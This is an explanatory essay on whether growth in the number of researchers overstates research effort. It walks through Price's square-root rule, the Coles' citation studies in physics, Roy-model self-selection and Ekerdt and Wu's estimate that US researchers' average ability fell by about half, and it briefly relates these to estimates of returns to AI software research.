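# Quality dilution in a fast-growing research field: does the number of machine-learning researchers overstate research effort?

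## What does quality dilution in a research field mean?

Quality dilution is a fall in the average ability of a field's researchers caused by a change in who works there, rather than a change in any individual's ability. It can happen when a field grows quickly and the newcomers are less able at research than the people already in it. The number of researchers then grows faster than the research effort it is meant to measure. Historians, sociologists and economists have argued over the effect since at least the 1960s, partly because it is easy to count a field's researchers but hard to measure their ability.

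Suppose a field has 100 researchers, each of ability 1, where ability means the amount of useful research a person does in a year. Another 100 people join, each of ability 0.5. Headcount, the number of researchers, doubles to 200, while average ability falls from 1 to 0.75. Effective research input, which economists write as Z, is headcount multiplied by average ability, so it rises by only 50%, from 100 to 150.

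Nobody in the original group got worse, and the total went up. Dilution lowers the average without lowering the total, as long as the newcomers do some useful work and don't hinder the others. This also limits how much dilution can explain. Doubling the headcount can at most halve the average, which would happen if the newcomers contributed nothing.

A decision to expand or cut the field depends on the marginal researcher, not the average one. The marginal researcher is the person who would join next if the field grew or leave first if it shrank. In the enlarged field, average ability is 0.75, but the marginal researcher's ability is 0.5. If all 100 newcomers left, the field would lose half its headcount but only a third of its effective input.

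The marginal researcher is less able than the average one under positive selection, when people who choose research are better at it than people who do not. Selection is not always positive, because it depends on how people choose careers. A boom brings money and prestige, which may attract people who would otherwise have gone into finance or surgery. If the 100 newcomers had ability 1.5, the average would rise to 1.25, effective input would reach 250, and headcount would understate the growth in effort.

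How unequal a field is doesn't determine whether growth dilutes it. Suppose the original 100 researchers were 10 stars of ability 5.5 and 90 people of ability 0.5. The average is still 1, and the stars do more than half the work. If the next 100 arrive in the same mix, the average stays at 1 and effective input doubles. If the next 100 all have ability 0.5, the average drops to 0.75.

### Other reasons why output per researcher falls

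Output per researcher has fallen sharply in many fields, and dilution is only one possible cause. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) discusses work by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, who compared the number of researchers with productivity growth in the whole economy. By their measure, each researcher became about 25 times less productive over ninety years. One explanation the blog's author heard at a conference was the most extreme form of dilution, in which only the best researchers in a field make progress and they are already in it. According to the same post, the number of people publishing astronomy papers grew about tenfold in fifty years. Even if every added astronomer had contributed nothing, dilution could have cut output per astronomer only to about a tenth of its earlier level.

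The rival explanations are easiest to see in what economists call the idea production function:

dA/dt = A^φ × Z^λ

Here A is the stock of existing knowledge and dA/dt is the amount that researchers add to it per year. Dilution enters the equation through Z, the effective research input. The exponent φ (phi) sets how strongly existing knowledge helps or hinders new discovery. With a constant research input, knowledge grows at a constant percentage rate when φ is 1 and at a falling percentage rate when φ is below 1. When φ is below 0, the absolute amount of new knowledge per year also falls. A model with φ below 1, in which steady progress needs a growing research input, is called a semi-endogenous growth model. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much of an increase in input is lost to duplication, as when two teams spend a year on the same result, and none is lost when λ is 1.

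A fourth cause, inexperience, does not have a symbol of its own. Newcomers may do less because they are new, and catch up later.

Each of these can produce the same fall in output per head. In the example, dilution took it from 1 to 0.75. If all the newcomers had ability 1, there would be no dilution, but duplication with λ at about 0.585 would still lower output per head to 0.75. A φ of −1 would do the same once the stock of knowledge had grown by a third, and so would newcomers working at half speed while they learn. The causes differ in whose output falls and in what happens afterwards.

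| Cause | Output of each original member | Output of each newcomer | Average if the field then stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality dilution | 1 | 0.5 | Stays at 0.75 |
| Inexperience | 1 | 0.5, rising to 1 | Climbs back to 1 |
| Duplication | 0.75 | 0.75 | Stays at 0.75 |
| Ideas get harder to find | 0.75 | 0.75 | Keeps falling |

To detect dilution, a researcher therefore has to compare newcomers with established members and then follow the newcomers for some years, because output per head across the field is not enough. Even this comparison can mislead. If a newcomer and a better-known researcher make the same discovery and the better-known one gets the credit, duplication will look like a lack of ability among the newcomers.

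### Price's square root

The worry that a growing field runs short of good people predates the equation. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, plotted the numbers of scientists, journals and papers back to the seventeenth century and found that they grew at a roughly constant percentage rate. According to a June 1963 review in The New York Review of Books, he held that science as a whole doubled every ten to fifteen years, while the number of very good scientists and the amount of very good work doubled only every twenty years.

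Price's rule was that the number of good scientists rises as the square root of the number of all scientists. A field that grows a hundredfold gets ten times as many good scientists, and a field that doubles gets about 41 percent more. The doubling times fit this rule only loosely, since it implies that the number of good scientists should take twenty to thirty years to double, twice as long as the number of all scientists. Price also thought that the cost of research rose as the square of the number of scientists. To triple its good scientists, a country would need nine times as many scientists and 81 times as much money, which the review put at more than double the gross national product of the United States.

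In the lecture *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, Price (1965) reported a related square-root pattern, in which about half the literature comes from about the square root of the number of authors. In a country with 1,000,000 publishing scientists, 1,000 would write half the papers and probably supply 70 to 80 percent of the important content. Doubling the group to 2,000 would add another tenth of the papers, so each of the second 1,000 would contribute, on average, about a fifth as much as each of the first.

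Price's square-root rule describes inequality at one moment, so it implies dilution only if it holds for fields of every size. In a field of 10,000 people, half the papers would come from 100 of them, each writing 50 times the average. In a field of a million, half would come from 1,000 people, each writing 500 times the average. The most prolific researchers can't increase their output that much, so either the average falls as the field grows or the rule fails at some size. In Price's own figures, papers and scientists both doubled every ten to fifteen years, which leaves little room for a large fall in papers per person. Any large fall would have to be in the value of the papers, as Price believed. He described a small hard core surrounded by a growing population whose contributions became slighter and less lasting as its numbers rose.

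The rule has not held up well as a law. *Price distribution*, a later paper in the journal *Scientometrics*, gives it an exact probabilistic form and reports no empirical support for the resulting distribution as a model of how much people publish. Robert Merton and Eugene Garfield, who admired Price, wrote in their foreword to the 1986 edition, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, that his methods had mattered more than his "provisional results". They also remarked that he liked to speak of laws where others would have said hypotheses.

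### Could science lose half its members?

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that science advances in great part through the work of mediocre people. In *The Ortega Hypothesis*, the sociologists Jonathan Cole and Stephen Cole (1972) tested this claim in physics by looking at whose work physicists cite. They came to a bolder conclusion than Price had in his book nine years earlier.

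They took the most-cited paper by each of 84 physicists and traced its references. Nintil's *Newton hypothesis*, an essay that quotes the study at length, gives the results. Sixty percent of the references went to people in the top nine departments, which held 21 percent of physicists. Seventy percent went to people with at least one honorific award, who made up 26 percent of physicists. Papers of minor importance also relied on work by the same elite. Most work was rarely cited. Of the articles that the leading journal *Physical Review* published in 1963, 80 percent drew four citations or fewer in the 1966 citation index, and 47 percent drew one or none.

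From this the Coles drew the "tentative conclusion" that reducing the number of scientists might not slow scientific progress. In physics, they had in mind roughly halving the number of new PhDs each year. In the terms used above, they were claiming that the marginal physicist contributes close to nothing, whereas the marginal researcher in the example contributes half as much as an original member. Dixon (1972) was less tentative, writing in *Shoddy research*, a column in *The Spectator*, that they had "demolished" Ortega's idea and that research might not suffer in the least from a cut.

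The Coles found that 15 to 20 percent of the work cited by important papers came from outside the elite, and they saw this as an obvious objection to their view. They answered that these contributors were replaceable. Murray Gell-Mann, the theorist of quarks, would be hard to replace, they argued, but a physicist he had cited once would be much easier to replace.

The Coles also raised a harder problem, which is who would leave. If a smaller field loses only its borderline candidates, little research is lost. But a cut might also persuade some very bright students to choose another career, and admissions committees cannot select people who never apply. The Coles hoped that fewer scientists with more resources each would make the career more attractive. They had shown inequality, but this was a guess about self-selection, which citation counts from a field of a given size cannot test.

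Other critics questioned the use of citations as evidence. As Nintil recounts, MacRoberts and MacRoberts argued in 1986 that bibliographies omit much of what a scientist has drawn on, including work by lesser-known contributors. Nintil thinks unacknowledged influence is probably even more concentrated than acknowledged influence, and so doubts that these omissions save the Ortega hypothesis, but concedes that this would need testing. Turner and Chubin had suggested in 1976 that differences in talent might be small, and that early luck and the habit of crediting scientists who are already famous could produce much the same citation pattern. If they are right, citation counts are a poor guide to physicists' ability.

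The most direct reply to both Price and the 1972 paper came from one of the Coles, Stephen, writing with Meyer in *Little science, big science revisited* (1985). They used hiring in American physics departments that granted PhDs as a natural experiment, because the number of new assistant professors rose sharply in the early 1960s and then fell sharply. If expansion had brought in weaker scientists, the share of new hires doing noticeable work should have dropped in the boom and recovered in the slump. But the share of each year's entrants who published something that drew at least one citation in their first three years stayed roughly constant from 1963 to 1975. Cole and Meyer concluded that the number of scientists able to contribute grows in proportion to the number who enter, and that their data supported neither Price nor the earlier suggestion that science could shrink without loss.

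This is better evidence on dilution than anything in the 1972 paper because it follows entrants while the size of the field changes. But one citation in three years is a low bar, and the share of entrants who clear it could hold steady even if the number of outstanding physicists grew more slowly than the field. The evidence also does not support the idea that everyone contributes. Nintil reports that 45 percent of those hired between 1963 and 1965 received no citations over eleven years, in a count that covered the two leading physics journals. The proportion of new professors who left little mark was about the same, though, whether departments were hiring many or few. PhD-granting departments had already selected these entrants, so the result may not apply to a field where most newcomers are not selected this way.

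### Why the count matters for AI

Estimates of how fast AI research effort turns into progress need a measure of that effort, and the number of researchers is one of the easiest to get. One such estimate is the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Above a threshold of r = 1, AI systems that had fully taken over the research could speed up their own improvement, because each doubling of efficiency would take less than a doubling of cumulative input.

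Suppose software efficiency doubled while the number of researchers also doubled. If the newcomers were as able as the existing researchers, effective research input doubled too, and r is 1. If they were half as able, effective input rose by only half, which is about 0.58 of a doubling, and r is about 1.7. If they were 50% more able, effective input rose to 2.5 times its original level, and r is about 0.76. Progress and headcount are the same in all three cases, so whether r is at, above or below the threshold of 1 depends on the newcomers' ability.

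## When does adding researchers lower their average ability?

How able new researchers are depends on what attracts them to research and what they give up to do it. Economists study such choices with the Roy model, from A. D. Roy's 1951 article on the distribution of earnings. In Roy's account, each person has some skill at both hunting and fishing, can do only one, and picks the one that pays them better. Because people choose this way, the average fisherman's income is a poor guide to what a hunter would earn by fishing. Hotz (2011), in *The Roy Model of Self-Selection*, describes the belief Roy was arguing against, that if fishermen earned more on average than hunters, a hunter who switched to fishing would gain the difference.

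### Do the best fishermen fish?

Taber (2015), in *The Roy Model*, describes a village where people either fish or trap rabbits. A villager's wage is the size of the catch times its price. Everyone knows what they would catch in either occupation and chooses the one that pays more.

Suppose the villagers all hunt rabbits equally well, but some are better at fishing than others. Anyone whose fish would sell for more than the rabbits they could catch goes fishing, and everyone else hunts. If the price of fish rises, some hunters switch to fishing. They are worse at it than everyone already fishing, so the average catch per fisherman falls.

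Now suppose the two skills go together, but hunting skill varies more, so that a villager who is twice as good at fishing as another is four times as good at hunting. The best fishermen hunt, because their talent earns more that way, and the people who fish are the weakest at both. If the price of fish rises, the weakest hunters switch first. They are better at fishing than anyone already doing it, so the average catch goes up.

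The same reasoning applies to the choice between research (fishing) and whatever else a capable person might do (hunting). Most real cases lie between these two extremes, because research ability and earning power elsewhere are imperfectly related. Let β be the average percentage increase in earning power elsewhere when research ability is 1% higher. When β is below 1, able people have more to gain from research than from other work, so they enter research first and higher research pay brings in weaker people. When β is above 1, the ablest potential researchers are doing something else, and higher research pay brings them in. When β is exactly 1, growth does not change average ability.

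This rule comes from the standard version of the model, in which the logarithms of both skills are normally distributed. Heckman (2021), in *The Roy Model and the Generalized Roy Model*, shows that a higher price for a skill lowers the mean log skill of the people using it if the variance of that log skill exceeds its covariance with the other, and raises it if the covariance is larger. (β is the covariance divided by the variance.) The two occupations can't both be short of their own best people, because that would require a correlation above 1 between the log skills. The level of pay determines how many people do research, but whether the next one is better or worse than those already there depends on β, not on pay.

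Honore and Heckman (1990), in *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model*, found that most of the model's main implications don't require a bell curve. They still hold if differences in skill have a log-concave distribution, which roughly means one peak and no very fat tails. Few hold under more general distributions.

Some evidence from the wider economy suggests that expanding a sector usually lowers the average effectiveness of its workers. Young (2014), in *Structural Transformation, the Mismeasurement of Productivity Growth, and the Cost Disease of Services*, used changes in defence spending to estimate how growth in a sector's share of employment affects this average. The estimate was substantially negative but imprecise. It concerns whole sectors, so it is at most a reason to expect dilution in research before looking at research itself.

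### The condition for dilution

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, apply the Roy model to researchers. In their model, average ability falls as the field grows whenever

dZ/dN < Z/N

where N is headcount and Z is effective research input. The left side is the ability of the marginal researcher and the right side is the average. This is the arithmetic of any average, and it holds whatever the reason people join.

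Adding researchers lowers their average ability when the newcomers are less able, on average, than the researchers already in the field. This can happen even when the newcomers are far more able than the general population.

In the Roy model, the marginal researcher finds research and their best alternative equally attractive, and may have high or low ability. Both a weak researcher with poor prospects elsewhere and a brilliant one with a hedge fund offer can be on the margin, and a small rise in research pay brings in both. Whether average ability falls depends on how many there are of each, so the condition for dilution can fail.

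People who change occupation can also be good at one job and bad at the other. Hotz takes three patterns from a 1987 paper on immigration by the economist George Borjas. If skills in the two places are closely related, movers are above average in both when pay is more spread out in the destination, and below average in both when it is less spread out. If the skills are only weakly related, movers can rank at the bottom in the place they leave and near the top in the place they enter, as when a bad salesman turns out to be an excellent mathematician. This is called refugee sorting. How well someone did in their last job is therefore weak evidence of how good a researcher they will be.

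### Recruiting from the top down

In the simplest case of dilution, everyone would earn the same outside research, just as everyone in the village catches the same number of rabbits, and research pays in proportion to ability. As research pay rises, people enter strictly in order of ability, starting with the best, so each new entrant lowers the average.

Suppose also that ability follows a Pareto distribution, which economists often use for wealth. The share of people with ability above x is (m/x)^α, where m is the lowest ability anyone has and α is the tail index. A lower α means a larger gap between the best people and the rest. The top 1% of people have at least 4.6 times the minimum ability if α = 3, and at least 10 times if α = 2. The average is finite only if α is above 1.

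The effect of growth follows in four steps:

1. A field that takes the best N people out of a population of M has an entry bar x, where N = M × (m/x)^α. Rearranged, x = m × (M/N)^(1/α). The marginal researcher's ability is exactly x.
2. The part of a Pareto distribution above x is another Pareto distribution with x as its minimum, and its average is x × α/(α − 1). With M fixed, average ability therefore falls as N^(−1/α).
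3. Effective research input is N times the average, so it grows as N^(1−1/α).
4. Dividing the bar by the average gives (α − 1)/α, so the marginal researcher has 1 − 1/α of the average ability.

The dilution factor κ (kappa) is the growth rate of effective research input divided by the growth rate of headcount, and in this case κ = 1 − 1/α. If α is 2 and headcount grows by 10% a year, effective input grows by about 5% a year. The table shows what happens when headcount grows tenfold.

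| Tail index α | Effective input after a tenfold expansion | Average ability afterwards, as a share of its earlier level | Marginal researcher's ability, as a share of the average | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.2 times | 22% | 33% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 3.2 times | 32% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4.6 times | 46% | 67% | 0.67 |

Greater inequality in ability makes dilution worse here only because people enter the field in order of ability, most able first. The more unequal their abilities, the further later entrants fall below the researchers already there.

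With α = 2, effective input grows as the square root of headcount. Price's rule has the same form but describes the number of good scientists. If a field strictly recruits the most able people first, that number stops growing once every good scientist has joined. Cole and Meyer's physicists also fit this case poorly, because recruiting the most able first would have lowered the share of the boom's newcomers whose work was cited, and that share held steady.

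Salaries would not reveal the dilution. With α = 2, attracting ten times as many people requires pay per unit of ability to rise 3.2-fold, but average ability falls by the same factor, so average pay per person does not change. The wage bill rises tenfold and buys 3.2 times as much research.

Under a Pareto distribution, or the similar Fréchet distribution, a 1% rise in the rate of pay always lowers average ability by 1%. Ekerdt and Wu see this as a reason to avoid the Pareto distribution when measuring dilution, because using it would mean assuming the strength of selection they want to estimate. They use a lognormal distribution for their own estimate of the ability of US researchers.

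The shape of the ability distribution makes a large difference. Suppose ability follows an exponential distribution, in which extreme ability is much rarer than in a Pareto distribution, and a field grows tenfold. If it grows from the best person in 1,000 to the best ten in 1,000, its effective input rises 7.1-fold, so κ is about 0.85. If it grows from the best tenth of the population to all of it, effective input only triples and κ is about 0.48. κ is constant only in the Pareto case. With thinner tails, dilution is mild while a field is small and gets worse as the field takes in more of its pool.

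### Random hiring, imperfect hiring and a growing pool

Real fields never recruit strictly in descending order of ability. At the other extreme, people might enter research for reasons unrelated to ability, such as where they grew up or which lecture they attended. Newcomers are then a random sample of the population, as the existing researchers were, so average ability stays the same and κ is 1.

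Hiring at random prevents dilution only if the field has always recruited without regard to ability. In a field that was selective, it makes dilution much worse. Suppose a field consists of the best 1 in 1,000 people, α is 2, and the field then grows tenfold by hiring at random from everyone else. Effective input rises by only 28%, whereas hiring the next-best people would have multiplied it by 3.2.

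Between the extremes, recruiters judge ability with some error. Suppose the logarithm of ability follows a bell curve, and that a person one standard deviation above the median does 2.7 times as much research as the median person. The field again grows from one person in 1,000 to ten in 1,000. If recruiters rank people perfectly, the field's average ability falls by about half, from 18 times the population average to 9 times. If their rankings have a correlation of only 0.5 with the logarithm of ability, the field's average falls by 29%, from 4.8 times the population average to 3.4 times.

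Dilution is weaker with imperfect recruiters because they missed many good people when the field was small. They had found only about 5% of the best one in 1,000 before the expansion, compared with about 23% after it. Growth therefore still brings in people as good as any already there, which cannot happen when the ranking is perfect. Even so, the perfectly selected field has the higher average at both sizes.

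The population M can change too. In the derivation above, average ability depends on N/M, the share of the population that the field employs. If N and M both grow tenfold, the bar for entry and average ability stay the same. If N grows tenfold while M grows fivefold, the share doubles. With α = 2, average ability then falls by 29% and effective input rises about sevenfold.

Much of Ekerdt and Wu's argument depends on this point. In their model, dilution comes from a rise in the share of the workforce doing research, so it ends when that share stops rising, even if the number of researchers keeps growing with the population. Duplication, the loss represented by λ, depends on the number of researchers and continues as long as the field grows. A forecaster who mistakes dilution for duplication will expect the loss to continue after it has ended.

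Recruiting from new countries enlarges M just as population growth does. A field that has hired in only one country can grow fivefold without lowering its hiring standard if it opens its jobs to four more countries of the same size and with the same spread of ability. But the added people have to resemble the old pool in ability. Ekerdt and Wu separate the choice to go to college from the later choice to become a researcher. More graduates means more potential researchers, but if the extra graduates are less able than earlier ones, researchers' average ability can fall even when the share of graduates who become researchers doesn't rise.

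### A boom that raises the average

A field that was once small and poorly paid may still have many able people to attract. Suppose 1,000 people could do research in the field, 900 with ability 1 and 100 with ability 3. In other work, people of ability 1 earn $100,000 a year and people of ability 3 earn $300,000. The field pays everyone $60,000, so only people who love the subject join. One person in ten loves it, whatever their ability, so the field has 90 people of ability 1 and 10 of ability 3.

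Then the subject becomes fashionable, and employers start to pay for ability, offering $350,000 to people of ability 3 and $90,000 to people of ability 1. The other 90 people of ability 3 join the field, while people of ability 1 who don't care for the subject are still better off elsewhere. Headcount rises by 90% and effective input more than triples, so κ is about 1.8.

If the boom continues, employers run out of people of ability 3. They raise the lower offer to $110,000, and the remaining 810 people enter the field.

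| Stage | Headcount | Average ability | Effective research input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | 100 | 1.2 | 120 |
| After the abler people move in | 190 | 2.05 | 390 |
| After everyone else follows | 1,000 | 1.2 | 1,200 |

Over the whole boom, headcount and effective input both grew tenfold, so there was no dilution. But average ability had risen by 71% by the second stage and then fell by 41%. An estimate of dilution from one part of a boom may therefore not hold for the next.

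Whether growth lowers average ability depends largely on how able the early enthusiasts are. In the example, love of the subject was unrelated to talent for it. If the people who loved it had been the 100 with ability 3, the average would have started at 3 and any growth would have lowered it. People often enjoy what they are good at, so this may be partly true in most fields. But early enthusiasts for an unfashionable subject are a small group, and they are unlikely to include most of the people who could do it best.

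The Roy model gives the same result when β is above 1, without assuming that people love the subject. Heckman works through the case in which the people best at one occupation mostly work in another. If the reward for skill in the first occupation rises, some of them switch to it, and average earnings there rise by more than the reward does because average skill has also risen. He notes that in 2008 the economists Casey Mulligan and Yona Rubinstein similarly attributed part of the rise in women's wages to a change in the mix of women who took paid work.

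In this case, average ability can also rise in the occupation that loses people. The first people to leave finance for research would be the weakest financiers, but they are better researchers than the ones already there. Both averages go up, though nobody's ability has changed. When people move the other way, both averages go down.

Prestige can also raise average ability by attracting more applicants. If a boom increases the number of jobs tenfold and the number of people who want them twentyfold, employers hire half as large a share of applicants as before and can be more selective. If the spread of ability among applicants stays the same and α = 2, recruiters who always chose the most able applicants would raise average ability by 41%.

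Average ability can therefore fall or rise when pay and prestige increase. To tell which has happened, it helps to compare newcomers with established researchers, and to know what the newcomers would otherwise have done and whether the pool of potential researchers has grown as fast as the field.

### When a few people do most of the work

In all these examples, an accurate κ would be enough to convert headcount growth into growth in effective input. This conversion becomes impractical when a few people account for most of the progress. Under top-down recruitment with α = 1.1, the best 1% of researchers do about two-thirds of the work and κ is only 0.09, so a tenfold increase in headcount adds 23% to effective input.

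Headcount can misstate the growth of research effort even when a field doesn't recruit the most able people first. Suppose a field has 10 people of ability 80 and 1,000 people of ability 0.2, so its effective input, the sum of their abilities, is 1,000. If another 1,000 people of ability 0.2 join, headcount almost doubles but effective input rises by only 20%. If 10 more people of ability 80 join instead, headcount rises by 1% and effective input by 80%. If 1,000 people of ability 0.2 join in the same year that five of the top ten retire, headcount almost doubles while effective input falls by 20%.

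Luck also matters more in such a field. Suppose one potential researcher in 1,000 has ability 80, the rest have ability 0.2, and fields recruit at random, so growth doesn't dilute ability on average. A field of 100 people has about a one-in-ten chance of including anyone with ability 80. Its effective input is about 100 with one such person and 20 with none, so two fields of the same size that recruited in the same way can differ fivefold in the research they do.

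## How far has the ability of US researchers fallen, and what does that do to growth estimates?

Growth economists rarely have a measure of researchers' ability, so they often estimate the number of researchers from research spending. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with its results across the US economy and in several industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They found that in every case effort rose and research productivity, the results per unit of effort, fell. For example, doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

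In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) set out the calculation for the whole economy. They took US investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes software, music, books and films, and divided it by the average yearly earnings of men with at least four years of college. The result, which they called the effective number of researchers, rose 23-fold after the 1930s. Over the same period, growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines do not explain, slowed by less than half, so TFP growth per effective researcher fell 41-fold.

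Dividing spending by an average wage counts a researcher who earns twice that average as two researchers. Whether this adjusts for ability depends on whose wages are averaged.

Suppose a field starts with 100 researchers of ability 1, who earn 100 per unit of ability. It grows to 300 researchers with an average ability of 0.7. Pay per unit of ability is still 100, so the wage bill is 21,000. Meanwhile, the average ability of all college graduates falls from 1 to 0.8.

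| Wage used to divide 21,000 | Amount | Number of researchers it gives | Growth since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own average wage | 70 | 300 | 3 times |
| Average wage of all graduates | 80 | 262.5 | 2.6 times |
| Pay per unit of ability | 100 | 210 | 2.1 times |

The right answer is 210 (300 × 0.7). Dividing the wage bill by the researchers' own average wage just gives the headcount, because dilution lowers both by the same proportion. Dividing by the graduate wage corrects for part of the dilution. The correction would have been complete if graduates' ability had stayed at 1, and there would have been none if their ability had fallen to 0.7.

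Ekerdt and Wu make this criticism of Bloom and colleagues. The correct divisor is pay per unit of ability, which nobody can work out from average pay without already knowing average ability. The problem is serious if Ekerdt and Wu are right that nearly all the dilution comes from a fall in the ability of graduates in general, because dividing by the graduate wage would then remove almost none of that dilution. In their July 2026 appendix, they also find similar growth since 1960 in the effective number of researchers and in their own plain headcount.

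### Finding the researchers

Ekerdt and Wu estimate the average ability of US researchers. Their article is forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*. A November 2024 draft covers 1960 to 2017, and the 2026 appendix extends the estimate to 2021.

Ekerdt and Wu identify researchers using the National Survey of College Graduates, which the National Science Foundation has run since 1993. They count people as researchers if they report that their main activity at work is research or development and they work in science, engineering or a related occupation. Job titles alone would have been a poor guide, because in a third of science and engineering occupations, fewer than 40% of graduates mainly do research.

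The census goes back further but doesn't record work activities. They therefore used the survey to calculate the share of graduates in each occupation who do research, and applied it to graduates in the census. For the appendix, they used the same share in every year, so if 60% of graduate chemists in the survey do research, 60% of graduate chemists in the 1960 census count as researchers. These shares barely changed between 2003 and 2021, but there is no survey to confirm that they were the same in 1960. For the draft, they instead assumed that each occupation's share had changed at a constant rate. The two methods give similar trends.

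By the draft's count, researchers rose from 0.6% of the US labour force in 1960 to 1.4% in 2017. Graduates rose from 10.5% of the labour force to 37%, while the share of graduates doing research fell from 5.6% to about 3.7%. The number of researchers therefore grew faster than the labour force only because graduates became a much larger share of it. Similarly, in 18 rich countries, the number of researchers doubled on average between 1980 and 2010, but their share among graduates fell by about a fifth.

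### Inferring ability from pay

In Ekerdt and Wu's model, pay depends on the going rate for a type of work and on two kinds of ability. General ability raises a graduate's output in any graduate job and determines who goes to college. A graduate's specific ability differs between research and other graduate work and determines which they choose. Everyone without a degree does equally well in this model, so college always attracts the people with the most general ability first.

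When more people go to college, the average general ability of graduates has to fall. How far it falls depends on how much ability varies in the population, and Ekerdt and Wu estimate that variation from the spread of pay. If college expands from the most able tenth of people to the most able third, graduates are no longer fairly similar, because the group now includes much less able people, and their pay becomes more unequal. The more ability varies, the more the spread of pay widens and the further average ability falls.

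Ekerdt and Wu measure the spread by the variance of log earnings, which depends on proportional differences in pay. Between 1960 and 2017, it rose by 0.21 among researchers, roughly doubling, by 0.24 among other graduates, and by less among people without degrees. Their appendix shows that almost all of the increase came from wider differences within occupations. The increase also appears among researchers under 35, so it is not just the result of an ageing workforce in which older researchers earn more for past discoveries.

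The pay of people who change jobs is separate evidence on the choice between research and other graduate work. The survey followed some of the same people in 2010, 2013 and 2015. Ekerdt and Wu assume that people who moved into or out of research between surveys were close to indifferent between research and other work, and so resemble the marginal researcher. About 20% of researchers left research between surveys, while 1.2% of other graduates entered it. Adjusted for gender and race, the pay of those who left had been 5.2% lower than that of the researchers who stayed. Those who later entered research had earned 13.4% more than the graduates who stayed in other work.

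The marginal researcher therefore seems to be weaker than the average researcher but stronger than the average graduate in other work. The Current Population Survey shows the same pattern for science and engineering as a whole. People who left these occupations had earned about 15% less than those who stayed, and people who entered them had earned about 22% more than those who stayed out.

In the Roy model, β is how much earning power elsewhere rises with research ability, and these results correspond to a β below 1. Ekerdt and Wu's draft estimates imply a β of about 0.8 for the two specific abilities. That is close enough to 1 that the choice between research and other graduate work has little effect on average ability.

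But job changes are imperfect evidence of ability. An able postdoctoral researcher who leaves a low-paid temporary job for industry would still count as a poorly paid leaver. The pattern also holds among workers under 35, but this does not remove the problem, because most people in such jobs are young.

### A fall of about half

Ekerdt and Wu chose the values in their model that best reproduced these changes in pay and employment. In the appendix, they estimate that the average ability of US researchers fell by 52.6% between 1960 and 2021. Their earlier draft put the fall at 48.9% by 2017. They repeated the newer estimate on 1,000 random resamplings of the data, and the results lay roughly between 45% and 60%. The range accounts for sampling error but not for the possibility that the model is wrong.

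Ekerdt and Wu's estimate covers only the effect of changes in who becomes a researcher. They hold the distribution of ability in the population fixed, so they leave out any gains from better schooling, training or equipment. The estimate therefore doesn't mean that a typical researcher today is half as capable as one in 1960.

Nearly all of the fall in researchers' ability comes from the growth of college education. Graduates' choice between research and other work slightly raised researchers' ability, because graduates who go into research tend to be more able than those who don't, and a smaller share of graduates went into research in 2017 than in 1960.

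In the model, the link between college expansion and researchers' ability depends on the strong assumption that general ability does not affect whether a graduate chooses research. Researchers are therefore a random sample of graduates in terms of general ability. When weaker students start going to college, their share of research jobs rises as fast as their share of degrees.

Suppose a country has 100 graduates of general ability 2, and 10 of them do research. College expansion adds 300 graduates of ability 1, and research grows to 40 people. If researchers are a random sample of graduates, their average ability falls from 2 to 1.25. If at least 40 graduates of ability 2 apply, and employers and doctoral programmes can pick the most able applicants, the average stays at 2.

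Research employers select on general ability to some extent, so the model probably overstates how much of the dilution among graduates carries over to researchers. But as college expanded, pay inequality rose almost as much among researchers as among other graduates. If employers had hired only the most able graduates, it should not have risen much among researchers.

Immigration also complicates the estimate, because it enlarges the pool from which the country recruits. Ekerdt and Wu estimated a version of the model that separates immigrants from people born in the United States, for 1970 to 2021. If the two groups have the same distribution of ability, researchers' average ability fell by 37.6% over this shorter period. If ability alone explains the differences between the groups in pay and in the share doing research, the fall was 31.7%. But the second assumption implies that the average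 immigrant has more research ability than 95% of people born in the United States. Ekerdt and Wu find this implausible and treat the 31.7% figure as a bound.

Dilution also seems to have been fastest early on. Combining the 37.6% figure with the 52.6% fall since 1960 implies a fall of about 24% in the 1960s alone, although the two figures come from different versions of the model.

### Test scores and patents

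Two further checks do not use pay. The first compares scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which covers reasoning and school subjects, in two national samples of young Americans, one first surveyed in 1979 and the other in 1997. Ekerdt and Wu followed both groups for 25 years to see who became a scientist or engineer. The scores of scientists and engineers were lower and more spread out in the 1997 group, while those of other workers did not change in this way.

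This supports the two most important parts of their account, that average ability fell and that its spread widened. People took the test when they were young, so the result cannot be due to changes in how employers pay researchers. A general fall in test scores would have affected other workers too. But the comparison covers all scientists and engineers, many of whom do no research, and a school-level test probably can't distinguish well between good and outstanding researchers. The comparison is therefore better evidence that ability fell than that it fell by half.

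The second check uses all US utility patents (the ordinary patents for inventions) granted between 1980 and 2019. Ekerdt and Wu grouped inventors by the decade of their first patent. They took the patents from the first ten years of each inventor's career and counted the citations those patents received within ten years of being granted. They then compared the groups, adjusting for the year of the patent.

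| Decade of first patent | Difference in log citations from 1980s entrants | Approximate difference in citations |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s | −0.140 | 13% fewer |
| 2000s | −0.362 | 30% fewer |
| 2010s | −0.567 | 43% fewer |

Adjusting for the field of technology and the number of co-inventors changes the last figure only to −0.543. Later entrants also produced fewer breakthrough patents, but the same adjustments almost eliminate the difference between 1980s and 1990s entrants.

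Ekerdt and Wu warn that inexperience could explain some of the gap. They treat an inventor's first patent as the start of their career, so they can't fully separate experience from the decade of entry and the year of the patent. Average experience in their data is similar for all four groups, at about two years.

Similar averages don't rule out bias, because of the ten-year limit. Someone who first patented in the 1980s is out of the data by the end of the 1990s, so 1980s and 2010s entrants never appear in the same year. The gap of 0.567 is instead the sum of the gaps between neighbouring decades, and in each of these three comparisons the earlier entrants are more experienced. In 1994, for example, the remaining 1980s entrants were five to nine years past their first patent, while the 1990s entrants were in their first few years. If inventors improve with experience, each comparison makes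 the later group look weaker than it is, and the errors add up.

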